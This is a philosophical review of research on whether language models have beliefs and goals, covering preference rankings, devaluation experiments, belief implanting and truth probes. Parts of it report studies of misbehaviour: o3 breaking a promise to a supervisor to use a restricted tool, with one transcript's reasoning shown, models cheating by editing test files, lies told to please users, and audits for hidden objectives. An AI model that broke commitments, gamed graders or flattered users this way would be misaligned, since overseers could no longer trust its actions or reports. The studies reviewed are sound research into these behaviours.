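The researchers first worked out how seven models ranked four kinds of outcome: government policies, and saving people of various nationalities, people of various religions, and animals of various species. The rankings were coherent enough to predict, on average, 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back. Each model then wrote essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical failures and translations from Chinese. The prompt described a competition whose sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. In one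 version the outcome came from the top third of that model's ranking, and in the other from the bottom third. Three language models judged the entries without being told which outcome was on offer.

| What the researchers compared | Share of contests won by the first |
|---|---|
| A highly ranked outcome and a low-ranked one | 51.2% |
| An instruction to make a great effort and no such instruction | 76.8% |
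| "You are a world-class essayist" and "You are a skilled essayist" (or translator, etc.) | 61.2% |
| A harmful outcome and no stated outcome | 40.5% |

The highly ranked outcomes made no reliable difference to the quality of the models' work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling the models to try harder improved their work in 25 of the 28, so they were capable of doing better. They also did worse work when winning would fund something harmful, so they weren't simply ignoring the sponsor.

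This is the most direct evidence that the rankings are not sets of desires, at least for writing tasks. A sceptic could say that the models didn't believe in the sponsor. The worse work for harmful causes counts against that, but not decisively, because training might have produced a reflex against harmful text that doesn't depend on believing the offer. The models may also have had a stronger desire to do the job as asked, which kept a weaker one from affecting their work. A conscientious translator who cares more about elephants than about cockroaches may work equally hard for both charities.

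The rankings do predict some other behaviour. Zhou and Ackerman describe work by Slama and colleagues, who found that models' preferences matched their donation advice and patterns of refusal, but had mixed or no effects on their task performance. Giving donation advice is close to answering the original question, since the model again has to pick the better outcome.

### Measuring how far a goal explains behaviour

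Matt MacDermott and colleagues, in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), turned Dennett's idea of predictive usefulness into a number. We choose a possible goal and predict a system's actions on the assumption that it is more likely to do whatever serves that goal better. The score depends on how much these predictions improve on random guessing:

score = average of log₂(probability predicted for the actual choice ÷ probability of guessing it at random).

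Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses between a train and a flight, and each time one of the two serves the goal better, always by the same amount. If the agent picks the better option nine times out of ten, the best prediction gives that option a probability of 0.9. The score is then 0.9 × log₂(0.9 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.53 out of a possible 1. An agent that always flies scores 0 if flying is better only half the time.

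But the same agent would score 1 if we took its goal to be booking flights. Armstrong and Mindermann raised this problem, that for any behaviour there is some goal that fits it. We can reduce the problem by considering only goals about results, such as the user's arrival, and varying which action produces them.

*Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (Everitt et al., 2025) measures how fully models use their abilities to pursue a goal they have been given. It tests the abilities separately, in subtasks, then compares each model's performance on the whole task with what those abilities should make possible. For example, a model that measures blocks accurately when that is its only job, but carelessly when it has to build the tallest tower, is not making full use of its ability.

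Most of the models did less than they could have, by a fairly consistent amount across tasks. Prompts meant to motivate them made only a moderate difference. The shortfall might indicate a weak desire, but it might also mean that a model has trouble combining skills it can use separately. Either way, the measure covers only goals that a prompt supplies, so it can't be used to determine whether a model has any others.

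### Four doubts about agents

Goldstein and Levinstein think that coding agents look like they have beliefs and desires. An agent seems to have beliefs about the current state of the code, to want to meet the user's specification, and to intend to follow its plan. They also raise four doubts.

The prompt sets the model's goal, but this matters little by itself, since a human assistant is also given goals by other people. The instruction "get me to the meeting" gives a system no reason to book anything unless it is already disposed to do what users ask. So training may supply a lasting desire to do what users ask, and the prompt may supply the content of a temporary one.

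*The agent has no lasting memory.* Goldstein and Levinstein describe agents as starting each session with no memory of earlier ones, and so never building up a stable set of beliefs, but many agents now keep memories between sessions. OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that carries over between conversations in 2024, Anthropic did the same for Claude in 2025, and coding agents often keep notes in files that they read in later sessions. Even without such a memory, an agent could have beliefs for as long as a session lasts. People also forget some of what they believe, as Goldstein and Levinstein point out in answering a different objection.

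*The agent's goals come from several sources, with no clear order of priority among them.* Its behaviour reflects its original training on text, later training, the operator's instructions and the user's requests. Goldstein and Levinstein cite Raphaël Millière's argument that current training methods produce shallow tendencies that depend on the prompt, rather than real deliberation about what to do.

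In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide resources in simple games. Most models favoured equal splits and seemed to dislike inequality more than people typically do. But the researchers could shift them towards maximising payoffs by hiding the social setting or by using control vectors, which are patterns of numbers added to a model's activations.

People also have conflicting desires and share more readily with a stranger than with a bank. Hiding the social setting may have changed what the models believed about the game without changing what they wanted. To decide whether a patchwork amounts to a belief-desire complex, we need to know what happens when its parts conflict. Suppose the operator tells the travel agent to keep fares down and the user tells it that the meeting is vital. An agent with a complex will pay more as the meeting becomes more important.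 If the agent follows whichever instruction came last, its behaviour depends on a cue.

*The agent is unstable.* If rewording a prompt changes what a model does, it is hard to see the model as pursuing one goal by many means. Goldstein and Levinstein offer two replies.

The first possibility is that each session creates a separate agent. An instance playing chess wants to win and has no interest in poetry, and its desire to win explains its moves even if another instance of the same model is writing a sonnet. This view handles differences between tasks well, but it handles differences in wording less well. If a prompt that says "strike" and one that says "industrial action" create two agents with different desires, we cannot tell what either agent wants until we have watched it for a while.

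The other reply is that one stable desire, such as the desire to please the user, explains all the varied behaviour. Models might then say different things in different sessions because they don't always say what they believe. Training that rewards pleasing answers makes this plausible, and there is some evidence that it can teach models to please whatever grades them. But we could describe almost any answer as an attempt to please, so the hypothesis is useful only if we can use it to predict which changes should affect a model's behaviour and which should not.

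Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, asked five models to choose between countries and between outcomes, either with no further context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Changing the task shifted the models' choices far more than paraphrasing the question did. The broad order of fifty outcomes stayed the same, but the rates at which models traded one outcome for another changed by a median factor of 2.47. After a change of that size, a model that had treated one life in some region as worth two elsewhere might treat it as worth almost five, or only 0.8.

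Trhlik and colleagues conclude that a model has a family of stances, one for each context, rather than a single system of preferences. The pattern also fits a model with a stable desire to do each job well. A ghostwriter, for example, expresses different opinions in a newspaper column and in a video script, but doesn't change them when the editor only rephrases the request. Of the five models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to context in the comparisons of countries, and the small model Llama-3.1-8B was the least, as we might expect if stronger models are better at adapting to an audience. On this interpretation, we can learn from the rankings what a model believes the task calls for, but very little about how it would trade lives if it had to.

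### Weights, instance or persona

If each session is a separate agent, each instance has its own desires. But if a desire to please users explains what happens in every session, we might attribute that desire to the model itself.

Suppose a buyer and a seller both use the same model to negotiate the price of a house. If the *weights* have desires, they want the price to be both low and high. We could say instead that they have a single desire to get whatever price the current user wants. But the weights do nothing until a computer runs them on some text. In a footnote, Frankish similarly rejects the abstract model as the agent because abstract things have no causal power of their own. Frankish provisionally chooses a physical copy of the model on a server, but a single copy can serve the buyer and the seller at once, so it would also have conflicting desires about the price. Frankish allows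 that the agents might instead be short-lived activations of that copy in particular chats.

An *instance* avoids the conflict, because the buyer and seller have separate instances. It also includes everything the travel agent's decision depends on, both the general knowledge of strikes in its weights and the alert in its context window. The agent would not book a flight if either were missing.

A *persona* is a character that a model presents, such as the helpful assistant that many instances of Claude share. Personas help explain why separate instances act alike, and why telling an instance to play a villain can change its behaviour so much. But one instance can produce several personas at once. If the travel agent writes a story about a saboteur who wants to stop a train and a passenger who wants to catch it, we can predict the dialogue by ascribing those desires to the two characters,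 but neither desire affects which ticket the agent buys.

We can therefore ask which persona's beliefs and desires guide the agent's actions outside the story. If the assistant's always do, it makes little practical difference whether we ascribe the desires to the assistant or to the instance. If a prompt could make the saboteur's desires guide the bookings, it would matter little to the user that the saboteur was only a character. Chalmers's notion of a quasi-desire doesn't require us to choose a single bearer, so we can say that the saboteur has a quasi-desire to stop the train and that the instance has one to write a good story.

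The boundaries of an instance are not always clear. When a long task fills the context window, the software that runs an agent often has the model write a summary and continue from it in a new window. Strictly, this is a new instance, but it has the same task and most of the same information. An agent may also hand parts of a task to other instances, each of which gets only some of the information.

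### How much unity a complex needs

People's beliefs are less unified than they seem. David Lewis once believed that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railway nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel. According to the theory of *fragmentation*, Lewis had separate sets of beliefs, each consistent in itself, and he used different sets in different situations. He could find his way around without noticing the contradiction because he didn't use all three beliefs at once.

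Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo have developed this idea to deal with information that people can use for some purposes but not others. Many people cannot think of an English word that ends in "mt", but would agree at once that "dreamt" is one. It is hard to say simply whether they knew this beforehand. Elga and Rayo suggest describing such people with a table of the information available to them for each purpose, instead of a single list of beliefs.

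The travel agent might also need a table, because news of the strike could be available to it when it books tickets but not when it tells a visitor where to wait. It could still have a belief-desire complex for booking, as long as its credence about the train and its desire about the meeting are both available when it chooses a ticket. If the agent took the meeting's importance into account only when writing emails, the credence and the desire could not jointly produce a booking.

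Beyond that minimum, unity is a matter of degree. An agent that uses ten facts in ten kinds of task needs to store each fact only once if it is fully unified. If it is completely fragmented, it needs a hundred entries, one for each fact in each kind of task, and learning a fact for one kind of task doesn't change how it does the other nine. Those entries are hardly different from a list of habits, and calling them beliefs no longer helps us predict anything new. Most people are somewhere in between, and there is no reason to demand more unity from an AI agent.

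Fragmentation explains disagreements between instances of one model, such as when they reason differently about the same patient, less well than it explains Lewis's contradictory beliefs. Lewis's sets of beliefs were in one head, so he could correct the contradiction when he noticed it. Suppose that one instance of the travel agent is booking tickets while another is writing to the visitor. However well they reason, the second can't learn about the strike from the first unless they have some way to share information, such as a file of notes. With such a file, the two are more like fragments of one agent, provided that the second instance reads the note about the strike and tells the visitor not to wait at the station.

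## Changing one belief or goal and observing what the agent does

A rat that presses a lever for food may do so because it wants the food and believes that pressing produces it. Or it may have pressed so often that the sight of the lever is now enough to make it press, even if it no longer wants the food. In 1981 Adams and Dickinson distinguished these possibilities by changing how much the rats wanted the food. Researchers have recently run related experiments on language models, mostly by changing what the models believe.

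### Making the food unattractive

Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for sugar pellets. The rats also received another food regardless of what they did. The experimenters then gave some rats an aversion to the pellets by making them ill after they ate pellets, and gave the control rats an aversion to the other food. All the rats now disliked one of the foods, but only some disliked the food that the lever produced. Finally, the experimenters let all the rats press the lever again, but it no longer produced food.

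The rats that disliked the pellets pressed less than the controls. They had never fallen ill after pressing the lever, so they could not simply have learned that pressing was bad. They had to combine what they had learned at two different times, that the lever produces pellets and that the pellets are nasty. The test had to withhold food, because a rat that pressed out of habit would also have stopped if each press had brought it something it disliked.

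Psychologists call this procedure *outcome devaluation*. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* simulates a version in which the food is worth 1 before the devaluation and −1 afterwards. For a rat that combines a belief with a desire,

value of pressing = pellets expected from a press × value of a pellet.

If the rat expects one pellet per press, then when the value of a pellet falls from 1 to −1, the value of pressing immediately falls from 1 to −1 too. If the rat is pressing out of habit, the habit stays as strong as past rewards made it until the rat presses again and gets a different result.

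Cecilia Heyes and Anthony Dickinson argued in 1990 that we should not explain an animal's action by its beliefs and desires unless experiments show that the two interact rationally to produce it. Experimenters can test the desire by devaluing the outcome, and the belief by changing what the action does, for instance by delivering food only when the animal does not approach it. If the animal keeps approaching even though this loses it the food, it is hard to argue that it does so because it believes approaching will get it the food.

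### Overtraining and other complications

Rats that have had a lot of practice often fail the devaluation test. In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, devaluing the food reduced pressing in rats with 16 training sessions but not in rats with 31. This is the usual evidence that practice turns a goal-directed action into a habit.

However, devaluation also made no difference to rats trained for only two or eight sessions. These rats didn't seem to have the same habit as the overtrained ones, because they showed no preference for the familiar lever when they could also press an unfamiliar one, whereas the overtrained rats did. They may not yet have learned what the lever did, in which case they had the desire but not the belief.

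Practice does not always produce a habit, either. *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats* reports that rats pressing a lever for alcohol still responded to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. The schedule of rewards may explain why they differed from the rats with 31 sessions. The alcohol rats got more by pressing more, which tends to keep pressing goal-directed. The rats with 31 sessions could get rewards only at intervals, so pressing faster gained them little.

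The evidence about people is mixed. *A Sequential Sampling Approach to the Integration of Habits and Goals* cites several studies in which extensive training made people insensitive to devaluation, but *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit, Kindt and colleagues, 2018) reports five failed attempts to produce habits this way.

An animal may also fail because the experimenters haven't changed its desire as much as they think. Rats often have to taste a food in their new condition before its changed value affects how hard they work for it. A rat that keeps pressing might be acting on an outdated estimate of how much it will enjoy the pellets.

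Passing the test also has more than one possible explanation. *Predictive representations* (2024) points out that an animal could pass by storing a prediction of what eventually follows each action, without representing the steps in between, because the formula above needs only that prediction and the new value of a pellet. Experimenters could tell whether an animal represents the steps by changing one of them. For example, a rat that has to press a lever and then go to a food tray could learn separately that the tray is now closed. If it represents both steps, it can work out that pressing is useless. If it has only the stored prediction, it would still expect one pellet per press until it pressed the lever and found the tray closed.

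Even a rat with only the stored prediction would have a small belief-desire complex, because the prediction and the value of the pellet can change separately, and together they determine whether the rat presses. The rat would be poor at working out the consequences of what it learned, though.

### Devaluation for an AI agent

Suppose an AI agent learns through rewards that running an extra check on its work earns credits, which it can spend on computing time. In a separate task, it finds that credits no longer buy anything. The experimenters then return it to the original task without showing it how many credits it earns. The agent should stop running the check if it was doing so to get credits, but carry on if it was doing so out of habit.

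We can get a better control group for this experiment than for the one with rats. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, note that a trained machine can be compared with an identical copy that has not been through the same events. Because a model's choice of words is partly random, the comparison has to cover many runs.

But unlike a rat, a language model has read about people who stop working for worthless money, and it may stop because it is imitating those stories. Schulz and Scheuber examined 43 studies that used psychiatric terms for machines or induced comparable states in them, and none had ruled out this kind of extrapolation from training text. They suggest asking other models to predict the result from a description of the experiment. If those models predict it correctly, researchers can't tell from the result whether the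 agent's state really changed or the agent was continuing a familiar story. Schulz and Scheuber also distinguish between telling a machine about a state and letting the state arise from the consequences of its actions. Letting the agent discover that credits buy nothing would therefore be a better test than telling it so in the prompt.

An interpretationist would care less about extrapolation, as long as the model did what someone with that belief and desire would do in a wide enough range of new situations.

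An agent's goal is easier to change if it is written down. *AI Wellbeing* mentions a simulated character whose initial description included the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party. Experimenters could delete that goal from the description and leave the character's memories alone. If the character then stopped inviting guests but could still say who was free on 14 February, its information would not depend on its goal. This would test only the goal in the text, not any lasting desire that training had given the underlying model.

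Measuring how long an agent persists at a task is a poor substitute for devaluation. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* considers gauging a model's motivation by how many times it measures a block before submitting an estimate. The paper notes that models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output, so the count doesn't distinguish deliberate behaviour from habit. A model that was stuck would keep measuring even if the estimate no longer mattered.

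### Teaching a model what its grader wants

In reinforcement learning, a *grader*, typically an automatic program, scores the model's work. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intend, a model that wants to do what they intend will act the same as one that wants a high score. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes these two goals by changing what models believe about the grader.

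Researchers used *synthetic document finetuning*. In this method, an AI system writes thousands of news articles, memos and textbook passages set in a world where some false claim is true, and researchers train a model to predict this text. In this experiment, the documents described what graders and other parties preferred, but never showed an AI system acting on those preferences, because the model might then have imitated it.

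Their early experiments failed to isolate the model's goal because they changed the preference of only one party. They had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership, then taught it that an EU law required a certain style of code. The model reasoned that the leadership must want to comply with the law, and adopted the style. Similarly, a model that adopts a style after learning that its grader likes it might want a high score, or it might want to please users and assume that they like the style too.

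Højmark and colleagues therefore taught two copies of each model opposite things. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a coding task that they could finish only with a restricted tool. To get access to it, they had to promise a supervisor never to use it.

The researchers did this with an early and a late version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3, both from a capability-focused training run with no safety training. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise, over about 300 runs.

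| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing | Grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

Changing the belief roughly doubled the odds that the early version would break its promise, but multiplied the odds for the late version by about 68. In one transcript, the late version recalled that the leadership regarded any broken commitment as a failure, considered whether the grader would pass an honest refusal, concluded that it would not, and broke the promise. The researchers chose this transcript for its clarity, but it is a good example of an action that depends on both a belief and a goal.

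They also tested harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. They trained 36 copies of each of four versions of o3 and gave them 14 coding tasks. On average, later versions sided more strongly with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and EU law. When the documents set two of those last three against each other, the results changed comparatively little over training. All four versions were about equally good at answering direct questions about the documents, which suggests that they differed less in what they had learned than in how they used it.

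We would expect roughly this result if training had strengthened a desire for high scores. But training also changed many other things, including how long the models reasoned and how often they brought up the documents. The gap still grew when the researchers compared answers of similar length, and when they counted only answers whose reasoning recalled the documents correctly. The second comparison used few answers, because on ten of the tasks at most 1.1 per cent of the early version's answers qualified.

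A simpler explanation is that models associate coding tasks more with graders than with company leaders, and increasingly so as the models become better programmers. The late models might then follow whatever style they associate with graders without wanting a high score. Højmark and colleagues propose testing this by setting the grader's preferred style against Python's official style guide, which should be at least as closely associated with code, but they had not run this test. The broken promises are harder to explain this way, because they did not involve a choice of programming style.

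Further evidence comes from models that another group, Redwood Research, had trained to cheat on coding tests by editing the test files. When taught through documents about its grader's taste in code, a cheating version of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, shifted its style towards that taste by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the shift was only 15 points in the cheating version, compared with 2 in the original. The documents never mentioned editing test files, and a habit of editing them would not by itself make a model follow its grader's preferences about loops.

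### One goal and many beliefs

Changing one belief can show that an action depends on that belief, but not that one goal combines with many beliefs. Marks and colleagues (2025) came closer to testing this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They taught a model many invented facts about which answers *reward models* (AI systems that score another model's answers during training) score highly. They then tested whether the model acted on facts that it had never been rewarded for using. Højmark and colleagues, summarising this work, report that models taught in this way do behave accordingly.

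Suppose a model learns fifty facts about what reward models prefer, and training rewards it for acting on forty of them. If training produced forty separate habits, the model would have no reason to act on the other ten facts, but if it produced a single goal of pleasing reward models, the model would have a reason to act on all fifty. A new belief could then change its behaviour immediately, just as a rat that wants pellets could start pressing a second lever once it learns that the lever also delivers them.

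The rival explanation is that reading about a kind of answer makes a model more likely to give it. If thousands of documents mention that reward models like answers that end with a proverb, the model may use proverbs just because it has read about them so often. To test this, a second copy could read all the documents but receive no reward for acting on any of the facts. If it ended its answers with proverbs just as often, the shared goal would not help explain the proverbs. A stricter test would be to teach the rewarded copy that reward models *dislike* proverbs. The documents would mention proverbs just as often, but a model with the goal should avoid them.

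### Whether implanted beliefs are beliefs

All these experiments assume that training on documents changes what a model believes, not only what it says. Earlier methods of editing a model's facts often changed only its statements. The edit that made a model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome was a typical case. *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (Cohen, Biran and colleagues, 2023) measured the problem more systematically.

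The researchers edited facts in a model and then asked it about the consequences. For example, after giving the musician Prince a new brother, they checked whether the model also named him when asked about the siblings of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince). They counted only edits that had succeeded and questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand, so prior ignorance could not explain a wrong answer. Three methods of editing the weights of early models achieved average accuracies of only 38 to 66 per cent. In a sample of failures, the models usually gave a new wrong answer or none at all, rather than the old answer, which showed that the edits had disturbed related knowledge without updating it.

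Writing the new fact in the prompt, after the words "Imagine that", worked better. With LLaMA, an early open-weight model, it scored 29 percentage points higher than one of the editing methods. But the model was asked to suppose the fact, and people can work out what would follow from a supposition without believing it.

*Believe It or Not* (Slocum, Minder and colleagues, 2025) distinguished the two by arguing with the models. The researchers implanted 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time, using a persuasive prompt, a more recent method of editing weights, or 40,000 synthetic documents mixed with the same amount of ordinary web text. One claim was that cakes bake best at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers then had the model write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety in commercial bakeries and estimate what bakeries spend on maintenance.

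Editing the weights again did badly on such tasks. Prompting and training on documents both worked well, except that neither made models rely much on the most absurd claims in practical tasks. The two methods differed when the researchers challenged the models, either by telling them they had been trained on something false and asking what they really thought, or by having another AI system argue against the claim over several turns. Prompted models often gave the claim up, while models trained on documents usually kept it and sometimes tried to persuade the other system of it. Longer reasoning didn't reliably make them drop it either.

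So a prompt mostly produced something like a supposition, whereas documents often produced something much more like a belief. Even documents were less effective for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to think that gravity weakens with the cube of distance used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to find the errors in a passage. It is hard to say what that model believed, because which claim it used depended on the situation, as with Lewis's beliefs about Nassau Street.

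People's responses can also depend on how they learned something. Schulz and Scheuber describe an experiment in which people came to fear a face because they had received a shock after seeing it, had watched someone else receive one, or had only been told to expect one. All three groups reacted to the face when they could see it clearly. When it appeared too briefly for them to see it consciously, those who had only been told about the shock did not react.

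Training a new model for every false claim is expensive. In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) instead trained one model on documents about thousands of claims, with each document preceded by a tag stating the claim. They then put new claims in the tag. An answer counted as showing belief only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning the tag or the prompt. On simple questions, the original Qwen3-8B did this 9 per cent of the time. Training on 100 claims raised the figure to 65 per cent, and training on 10,000 raised it to 86 per cent.

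The original model often went along with a claim but said where it came from, so part of the improvement may come from the trained model learning not to mention its source. This concern is greater for a version that the researchers directly rewarded for leaving the source out. Sutradhar and Roger acknowledge that behaviour alone can't show whether a model believes a claim, so they also looked for signs of disbelief in the activations. The trained models still abandoned claims more easily when challenged than models trained on documents about a single claim.

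### A belief that changes without changing the action

An agent may act the same way even after its belief has been successfully changed. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied agents that moved around a simple grid. The agents sometimes revised their preferred move while reasoning, but changes in the correctness of their stated beliefs explained only a small fraction of these revisions.

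This could mean that the stated beliefs did little to guide the agents, or only that many of the changes were irrelevant to their goals. An agent that wants to reach a square to the north has no reason to change direction when it learns it was wrong about a wall to the south. Before counting such a case against the agent, experimenters have to work out which changes of belief should affect its behavior, given its goal.

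### Changing beliefs and goals separately and together

A *factorial design* tests every combination of the things experimenters change. For example, they could train some copies of a model to please graders and others to please users. They could then teach half of each group that graders like list comprehensions (a compact way of building a list in Python) and users like loops, and teach the other half the reverse.

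| Goal | Who likes comprehensions | Belief-desire complex writes | Habit writes | Reaction to "graders" writes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Please graders | Graders | Comprehensions | Comprehensions | Comprehensions |
| Please graders | Users | Loops | Comprehensions | Loops |
| Please users | Graders | Loops | Comprehensions | Comprehensions |
| Please users | Users | Comprehensions | Comprehensions | Loops |

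If we start from the top row and change either the belief or the goal, a model with the complex should switch to loops. If we change both, it should go back to comprehensions. Suppose it wrote comprehensions 90 per cent of the time in the top and bottom rows and 10 per cent in the other two. Changing the belief would then lower the rate by 80 percentage points under one goal and raise it by 80 under the other, so the average effect would be zero. An experimenter who averaged over the goals would wrongly conclude that beliefs about graders don't matter.

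Højmark and colleagues ran a similar experiment to check their method. They trained three copies of gpt-oss-120b, one to please graders, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The training used situations where these parties disagreed about matters other than the coding styles tested later. The researchers then taught copies of each model opposite beliefs about those styles. They had never rewarded a model for choosing a style to suit the party it served, so no model could have learned the right response to each combination of goal and belief as a separate habit.

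On short programming problems, each of the three models favoured the style it believed was liked by the party it was trained to please. When the documents gave graders and users opposite preferences, the model trained to please graders wrote comprehensions 81 percentage points more often if graders liked them than if users did. The models trained to please graders and leadership also shifted in opposite directions on three other kinds of task. On those tasks, the model trained to please users did not consistently favour users' preferences over graders', perhaps because gpt-oss-120b favoured graders to begin with.

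This is good evidence that a goal and a belief acquired at different times can together produce behaviour that neither would produce alone. It is weaker evidence about goals that arise in ordinary training, because Højmark and colleagues trained the models on reasoning that openly stated whom the models wanted to please. The researchers suspect that this taught surface patterns rather than deep preferences. A model might write that it wants to satisfy graders and then act consistently with what it wrote.

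The two changes also interfered with each other, as training meant to change only a belief weakened the goal. Before training on the documents, the three models took their own party's side in 67 to 72 per cent of new conflicts. Afterwards, they did so in only 37 to 46 per cent, though each still favoured its own party about three times as often as either of the others. An experimenter could measure this side effect by training another copy on irrelevant documents of the same length. The experimenter should also check that copies with different goals give the same answers about what graders like, since a goal can affect what a model infers about other people's wishes.

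Testing a larger set of beliefs requires many more copies of the model. One goal and two beliefs, each with two settings, make eight combinations, and one goal and ten beliefs make 2,048. Experimenters could train copies for a sample of the combinations and predict how the rest would behave. If putting claims in a tag became reliable enough, they could also change the beliefs without retraining the model each time.

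Eight combinations are enough to test whether the effect of one belief depends on another. Suppose some copies of a model want high scores and others don't care about them, some believe that a grader will score the task and others that nobody will, and some believe that graders like comprehensions and others that they like loops. The belief about what graders like should affect the code only if a copy wants a high score *and* believes that a grader will score the task. If the models were only reacting to what they had read about graders' taste in code, this belief would have the same effect in all four combinations of goal and belief about scoring.

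## Finding beliefs and goals in a network's activations

Researchers can record every number a language model computes, train a probe to read a belief from those numbers, then alter the numbers and see whether the model's action changes. Adams and Dickinson could not do this with their rats. It is difficult to make sure that a probe reads what the model believes, and not something that usually goes along with it.

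### Four conditions for a belief-like state

In *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein propose four conditions for calling an internal state belief-like. A state can meet each condition to a greater or lesser degree.

- *Accuracy*: what researchers read from the state should mostly be true, on subjects where they would expect the model to know the answers. Otherwise beliefs would do nothing to explain the model's success.
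- *Coherence*: the readings should fit together. If the model comes out as believing that Paris is in France, it should not also come out as believing that Paris is not in France. Rewording a sentence should make no difference, and the method should also work on combinations such as "Paris is in France and Proust was French".
- *Uniformity*: the same method of reading should work for cities, numbers, job applicants and anything else.
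- *Use*: the model should use the state as an agent uses a belief, to work out what to output.

Accuracy alone doesn't show that a probe reads truth, because researchers can check the probe only on claims whose truth they already know. Those claims also tend to be easy to verify online and widely believed, so the probe might be reading one of those properties instead. Researchers can test coherence without knowing the truth. For example, nobody knows whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even, but credences in "even" and "odd" should add up to 1. However, many other properties, such as being what most Westerners believe, are about as coherent as truth.

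Whether a model uses a representation is the hardest condition to test, though it is easy for grammar. After the word "People", a model should predict "are", and if researchers change its representation of the word from plural to singular, it should predict "is". A belief alone doesn't imply any particular behavior, which was Geach's objection to Ryle. An honest model that comes to believe the trains have stopped will tell the user so, but a dishonest one will say they are running.

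Herrmann and Levinstein suggest checking whether a model performs worse when researchers turn its true beliefs into false ones. Suppose a model has to choose an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple to take out in the rain. If researchers push its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards "false", it might choose the newspaper.

### Truth probes

A *truth probe* sorts activations by whether the sentence the model has just processed is true. It usually does this by finding one direction in activation space along which true and false sentences separate. Azaria and Mitchell built some of the first in 2023, using sentences without negations. When Levinstein and Herrmann added sentences such as "Paris is not the capital of France", the probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, about as good as guessing.

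Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, studied this failure by training probes at every layer of four small models. They scored each probe by how often it ranked a true sentence above a false one, so 1 is perfect, 0.5 is guessing and 0 is always the wrong way round. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" scored almost 1 on similar sentences from layer 4 onwards. On sentences like "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 scored about 0. Those probes were therefore reliably detecting something other than truth, perhaps whether the city and the country belong together. Probes from the middle layers scored well on both kinds of sentence.

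Bürger and colleagues found two directions at layer 12, one that follows truth however a sentence is phrased and one that reverses under negation. Poulis and colleagues later found that the reversing direction dominates before that layer and fades after it. The two directions therefore seem to be a stage in the model's processing, which researchers can easily mistake for the end result if they probe only one layer.

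The probes did worse when the model had to count. One task used sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany", followed by five cities. A probe trained on lists of two cities scored 0.57 on these, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82, so the information was available but in a different form. Putting "Is the following correct?" before a sentence also changed the directions, and for simple facts the new directions were almost at right angles to the old ones.

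Larger models may represent truth in a more general way. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2026) tested probes mainly on Llama 3.3 70B, using five kinds of truth: definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. Probes trained on one kind generally worked on the others, but they failed on lies the model told to please someone, scoring about 0.55. To collect these lies, the researchers asked the model science questions, then asked again on behalf of a user who claimed expertise and favoured a particular answer, and kept the cases where the model switched to that answer. A single probe trained on all five kinds and these lies together did well on all of them.

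Flaws in the probes may explain only part of the low score. A model told that somebody with a PhD in mathematics prefers answer A has some reason to change its belief about the correct answer, and if it did, its new answer was not a lie.

A probe that works on every subject does not show that the model has one general representation of truth. Suppose a model represents truth about cities along one direction and truth about sums along another. A probe trained on both could learn the direction halfway between them and classify both kinds of sentence correctly, even if the model never used that direction. Ying and colleagues suggest this kind of explanation for their results from testing whether the model uses the directions that probes find.

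In that test, the researchers added truth directions to the activations of a Llama model with 8 billion weights. Over 1,024 factual questions, they measured the ratio of the probability the model gave to the right answer to the probability it gave to a wrong one. Directions specific to one kind of truth raised this ratio by about 5 per cent on average, but the general direction lowered it by about 7 per cent. The general direction also carried information about flattery, which may be why it lowered the ratio.

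As of 2026, truth probes meet the first three conditions fairly well for simple sentences, but there is only weak evidence that models use the states the probes detect. Even a large effect on answers to factual questions would show only that the model uses the state to answer them. A searchable encyclopaedia can answer such questions too, but a belief should also affect what an agent does.

### An agent's map of a grid

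*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares an agent's actions with information read from its activations. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller relative of gpt-oss-120b, had to reach a goal square on grids from 7×7 to 15×15, some open and others like mazes. At each step the model received the whole grid as text, reasoned briefly and chose to move up, down, left or right.

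The agent did worse on larger grids and on those with more walls, but rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, it fetched the key in every run. On grids where the key was useless, it still picked it up in 17 per cent of runs, and three-quarters of its wrong moves took it towards the key. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. If so, this habit sometimes interfered with its pursuit of the goal.

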